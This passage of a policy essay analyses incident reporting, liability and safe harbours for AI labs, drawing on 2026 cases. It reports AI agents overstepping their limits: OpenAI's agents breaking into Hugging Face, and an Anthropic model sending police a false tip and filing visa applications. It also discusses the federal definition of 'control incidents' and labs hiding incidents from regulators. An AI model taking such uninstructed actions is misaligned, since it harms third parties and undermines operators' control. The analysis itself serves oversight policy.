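OpenAI notified the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, about the attack on Hugging Face. Fischer and Presta report that the office judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation.

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to notify the AI Office. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its results: death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face arguably caused none of these. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they are not binding.

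An executive at another lab could draw two opposite lessons from the inquiry. One is that filing a notice invites scrutiny, so a lab unsure whether an incident is reportable should not report it. The other is that a notice must be complete, since the AI Office said it objected to the content of OpenAI's disclosure, not to its agents' misbehaviour. That stated reason supports the second lesson, but an executive may care more about the burden of an inquiry than the reason for it.

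An example with invented figures shows when inquiries would discourage notices. Suppose an inquiry costs a lab $10 million in legal fees, staff time and bad publicity, and outsiders discover a quarter of hidden incidents. A lab caught hiding an incident faces the inquiry anyway and pays another $5 million for concealing it, so silence costs 0.25 × $15 million = $3.75 million on average. If the regulator opens an inquiry after one in five complete notices, a complete notice costs $2 million on average and the lab sends one. If every complete notice leads to an inquiry, a notice costs $10 million and the lab stays silent. Silence becomes the less expensive choice when more than 37.5% of complete notices lead to an inquiry.

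A regulator therefore needs to show labs that it treats complete and incomplete notices differently. For example, it could publish the number of notices it has closed without further action, leaving out the labs' names. It could also make clear that a full, early notice will count in a lab's favour if it later fines the lab.

OpenAI decided to notify the EU after Hugging Face had already announced the break-in, so its decision doesn't show how labs respond to this choice. With discovery almost certain, silence would have cost OpenAI about $15 million in the example, more than reporting would have cost even if it were certain to lead to an inquiry. Labs are most likely to be deterred from reporting when nobody else has noticed the incident, and those decisions leave no public trace.

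There is also a good case for the inquiry. METR's investigation could not establish who at OpenAI knew what in May, because OpenAI had excluded that question from its scope. The AI Office can demand documents, and the AI Act allows fines for incomplete or misleading answers. GovAI points out that the EU does not require an independent investigation after an incident, or routine sharing of lessons between developers. Without an inquiry, the AI Office would have had to rely on what OpenAI chose to provide. If the AI Office learns why the warning in May went no further and publishes the answer, other labs could benefit, although OpenAI would rather have avoided the investigation.

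### The October warning from Washington

The US government began with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it in late September 2026, committing to four layers of controls and audits. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The president also set up a task force called the Super Intelligence Force.

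On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its false tip and visa applications, the task force warned developers that they must report incidents and put things right. It said that delayed notification "will not be tolerated" and that companies that fell short could face unspecified consequences, according to Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*.

In the warning, the government claimed more authority than the law clearly gave it. The threat may still have had some force, because the government can hurt an AI company in many ways, including through contracts and export controls. But a vague threat is a poor way to encourage careful reporting, because a lab cannot tell which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, or what will happen if it gets either wrong.

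The task force criticised Anthropic for delay, which was fair to the extent that Anthropic took nine days to tell the Philadelphia police after finding the tip. But the task force did not appear to consider that Anthropic had volunteered the incidents and that they had done minimal damage. Another lab with similar incidents might conclude that it should report faster, or that Anthropic would have faced less criticism if it had said nothing.

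### Liability as a substitute for rules

The administration also threatened lawsuits. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that existing liability law would do more than new rules to make developers act safely. President Trump said the Justice Department should step in if models got out of hand.

Eastland writes that few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful its developer has to be. The developer and the customer both shape what an agent does, so each can blame the other. Fischer and Presta explain that the main federal law against hacking is also hard to apply to rogue agents, because prosecutors must prove that somebody intentionally accessed a computer without permission. When an agent breaks into a system on its own initiative, there may be no person who intended it.

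Liability has an advantage over a reporting duty because it gives labs a reason to prevent harm. In the earlier example of a lab deciding whether to test a model, doubling the cost of harm from an untested model made the lab willing to test even when it faced much more blame for what it might find. But liability for harm also increases *b*, so by itself it makes hiding an incident more attractive when the chance of discovery is low. A government that relies on lawsuits still needs some way to find out what happened.

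Uncertainty about penalties makes this worse. A lab that knew how much it would owe for a break-in could weigh that against the consequences of being caught covering it up. Without precedents, a lab's lawyers may assume the worst. The lawyers Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed about data breaches mostly responded to legal risk by keeping things out of writing.

### A federal definition that does not depend on harm

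The task force adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. It put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for labs to report incidents to the federal government, according to Hoefer. The next day, the government's standards institute (NIST), electronic intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for labs that train and test AI agents.

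The guidance defines a "control incident" as an event in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the explicit or implicit limits their operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep humans in charge. The event counts whether it happens in development, testing or ordinary use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the lab. A "control near-miss" is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one.

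These definitions classify an event mainly by what the agent did, which is their most important difference from the state laws for outcome-driven blame. By that standard, OpenAI's agents were probably already causing a control incident in May. The visa applications look like one too, as Hoefer argues.

NIST, NSA and CISA do not count an action as a control incident if an attacker directed it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that the agent reads. An agent could also cause a control incident without any hacking, by making an unauthorised payment, contacting a stranger or moving a machine in a way its operator had not allowed.

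Some cases will be hard to classify. Nobody told Anthropic's model to send the police a false tip, but it was told to invent tasks on random web pages, an instruction so broad that Anthropic could argue the model stayed within it. The word "significant" also leaves room for argument, and the agencies have put off designing a scale of severity. A lab that wants to keep an incident out of its count could use either ambiguity.

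The guidance could also change which accidents count as foreseeable. It recommends limiting agents to a short list of approved network addresses where possible, restricting how they communicate with one another, and designing security on the assumption that they will frequently find and exploit mistakes in it. A lab that loses control of its agents after October 2026 will find it harder to argue that nobody could have expected this. Critics can rely less on hindsight, because they can compare the lab's precautions with recommendations published beforehand. A careful lab can cite the same recommendations to defend itself after an unlucky result.

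But labs that follow the guidance would also create records that worry their lawyers. Hoefer notes that it calls for preserved evidence, logs that are hard to alter, an analysis of root causes and a report on what went wrong. These records would make a lab more likely to prevent another incident, but they would also make anyone suing over the last one more likely to win. The guidance includes notifying the government and sharing information with the public, but because it is voluntary, it cannot shield the resulting documents from a court.

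The agencies recommend that labs have people and AI systems attack their safety controls to find weaknesses, but that they use AI systems only where a stray action could not harm critical systems. This restriction could reduce testing for good reason. A lab that has dropped an AI-run test since October may be following the guidance, so researchers studying whether blame has stopped useful experiments would need to exclude those cases.

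### Whom the November advice protects

The task force met again on Thursday 12 November. Many accounts describe its discussions that day as a turn from threats to leniency. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news article from the software company Emergent, describes the result as a promise of lighter liability for AI companies that report critical incidents. It adds that officials thought the old standards for regulatory action might be outdated and discourage information sharing.

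Better sources describe different beneficiaries. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026), which cites an official statement, the task force discussed how to let providers of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, report attacks and weaknesses without fear of legal consequences. A newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the beneficiaries as companies affected by AI-driven cyberattacks. According to a summary in Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the task force urged agencies to give at least 12 months of regulatory flexibility to companies that voluntarily report security weaknesses and incidents in good faith, and wanted reporting requirements to be clearer and less duplicative.

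The difference matters in a case like the attack on Hugging Face. The advice would have helped the company under the newsletter's description, but might not have under Reuters' narrower one, because Hugging Face doesn't run a bank or a power grid. Neither description covers OpenAI as the company whose agents did the damage. For AI developers, Reuters reports only that Michael spoke about progress towards national standards for reporting safety incidents.

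The task force's November advice did not clearly withdraw its October warning. In October it threatened companies whose models cause incidents, and in November it offered relief to companies that suffer them, so the two policies are compatible. It is sensible to treat victims more gently, because a bank that reports a break-in has usually done less to cause it than the lab that ran the agent.

The advice also had no legal effect until agencies acted on it. On 7 December the administration followed it with a memo to federal agencies, which Stan (2026) describes in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months*, based on a Bloomberg report. Agencies have a year to encourage companies to voluntarily share information about cyber threats, including incidents they have no duty to disclose. Agencies are also expected to review their rules and propose ways to reduce the liability that reporting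 can bring. The memo did not immediately give companies that report incidents any new protection, and they remain responsible for fixing the weaknesses they report.

As described, the memo concerns threats that companies face, so it doesn't clearly cover a lab reporting its own agents. But a lab might qualify in some cases, such as when an agent discovers a flaw in a widely used program during an incident. The lab could report the flaw as a cyber threat and mention how it was found. Agencies will have to decide whether the protection covers the incident as well as the flaw. If it does, labs may start to describe their agents' misconduct as the discovery of vulnerabilities.

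An older law, passed in 2015 to shield companies that share information about cyber threats with one another and the government, is also in doubt. Reuters wrote in November that the law would expire the following month, while Stan wrote that its protections had lapsed in January. Either way, companies had reason to wonder how long the protection would last. A temporary safe harbour has the same problem, since a company can be sued long after 12 months of leniency have ended.

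### Different kinds of safe harbour

A safe harbour can protect the report, the company that files it, or the person who runs a test. These protections are very different, and supporters do not always make clear which they want.

American law already protects the report itself in one area, cyber incidents affecting critical infrastructure. Under a 2022 law (available on govinfo), nobody may use a company's report as evidence in court, or any drafts and other documents the company created solely to prepare it. The law also blocks lawsuits based solely on the fact that a company submitted a report. Governments generally may not use information they obtained only from the report to take action against the company, unless they expressly accept these reports in place of reports they require themselves.

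Even with this protection, a customer whose data leaked can sue over the leak and demand the company's server logs. The law is therefore closer to the apology laws for American doctors than to the FAA's waiver for pilots. But a confidential report to the government is less likely than an apology to alert victims, so in most cases the government or the company should also inform them.

| Arrangement | Who gets protection | From what | What it leaves out |
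|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 law on cyber incident reports | Companies that report as the law requires, and some that report voluntarily | Use of the report in court and, usually, by regulators | Lawsuits over the incident, based on other evidence |
| November 2026 advice | Companies hit by cyberattacks that report in good faith | Some regulatory action, for at least 12 months, if agencies agree | Private lawsuits and labs whose own agents cause harm |
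| December 2026 memo | Companies that voluntarily share cyber threats | Liability that agencies have yet to specify | The duty to fix the weakness |

GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours to encourage AI developers to report incidents early and candidly. It would combine them with measures that make incidents harder to conceal: independent investigations of serious incidents, rules on what data labs must keep, and more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it. Better tracing would have been useful in July, when Hugging Face announced a break-in without naming OpenAI. In the earlier calculation, the safe harbour lowers *b* and traceable agents raise *q*, so each makes disclosure more attractive. Combining them also lets the government offer a smaller concession, since a lab that expects to be identified has less to gain from silence.

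Another advantage of a trial is that a regulator could tell if it failed, by comparing the reports it receives with the incidents that outside assessors find in the same labs' logs. If the share of incidents that labs report stays low, the protection is too weak or fear of penalties was never the main obstacle. Denmark and the US hospital system both introduced protections for reports, but only the hospital inspectors had an independent count of unreported incidents.

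Almost no one has offered protection for tests. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in ten state bills on advanced AI. The bills impose duties on developers, not researchers, but a Michigan bill, for example, would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. A well-intentioned researcher who uses a model to search for weaknesses in a system may look much like an attacker to the developer, which then has a reason to block the work.

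This kind of safe harbour would help outsiders who test AI models or use them to test other systems, but it would do little for a lab in Lab B's position. To protect Lab B, a government would have to promise leniency for a properly designed test that still harmed people who had never agreed to take part. Promising not to fine the lab is easier to justify than preventing those people from claiming compensation.

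### Care, evidence and companies that need no help

Leniency can make companies less careful. The earlier testing example puts a number on the danger. There, the expected cost of not testing, in millions of dollars, was 0.10 × 0.20 × 30 = 0.6. Suppose regulators' penalties make up $10 million of the $30 million cost of harm, and a safe harbour waives them for any lab that reports the harm afterwards. The expected cost of not testing falls to

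0.10 × 0.20 × 20 = 0.4.

The lab's safe test is now worth running only if *B*, the blame for finding a fault, is below $1 million, whereas the limit was $3 million before. Because the government forgives the harm, the lab is less willing to look for the fault that causes it.

The government can solve this by attaching conditions to the waiver. If the waiver applies only to labs that ran suitable tests before release, a lab that skips them still faces the full $30 million. The government could also waive penalties for faults that a lab finds and fixes before anyone is hurt, which lowers *B* and makes testing more attractive. Aviation regulators similarly exclude deliberate violations and require airlines to correct the problems they disclose. Someone must be able to check whether a lab met these conditions, and could start with the list in the new guidance on agents.

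Victims may also object that if reports are secret and courts cannot use them, a person harmed by an agent may never discover who ran it or what the lab knew. This objection is strongest for AI, because the lab's own logs may be the only record of an agent's behaviour. It is much weaker against a rule that protects only the lab's analysis and leaves the logs available, as Schwarcz and colleagues proposed for data breaches. GovAI's recommendation that governments specify what data labs must preserve would also help, because a lab could otherwise delete its logs and keep only a protected report, leaving victims with no record they can use.

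No realistic safe harbour can remove every reason for labs to write cautiously, even one that separates analysis from evidence. A lab's most damaging document may be an email in which an engineer warned of the danger before the incident, and a victim would reasonably want to see it. Under the 2022 law's approach, the email would remain available because it was not written to prepare a report. It should remain available, because it shows what the lab knew when it acted and so helps a court judge the decision and not just the result.

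The hardest objection to answer is that AI labs may not need protection. Labs made most of the disclosures of 2026 without any promise of leniency, and they are mostly not legally responsible for their agents' break-ins. If a lab faces no penalty, waiving penalties does not help it, and the government gives up a threat it could have used later without getting anything in return.

Supporters of legal protection can reply that the legal risk is growing. New York and Illinois will start enforcing their laws in 2027, the EU can already impose large fines, and American officials are talking about lawsuits. A lab deciding today whether to write down an embarrassing finding has to consider what the law may be when a court reads the document. This is a fair reason to settle the terms of protection early, but a weaker reason to make them generous. Labs may be holding back reports because of bad press,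 which no statute can protect them from, and nobody has yet shown that the law is the cause.

Legal protection is easiest to justify for reports of near misses, because there are no victims to lose by it and other labs may learn as much from a near miss as from a disaster. But a lab has little reason to volunteer a near miss that nobody else would discover, even if it faces no penalty. Denmark dealt with this by promising immunity to air traffic controllers who reported near misses and threatening to fine those who did not. An equivalent rule for AI would need a clear definition of a near miss, which the federal guidance has begun to provide. It would also need someone with access to the logs to check for near misses that labs leave out.
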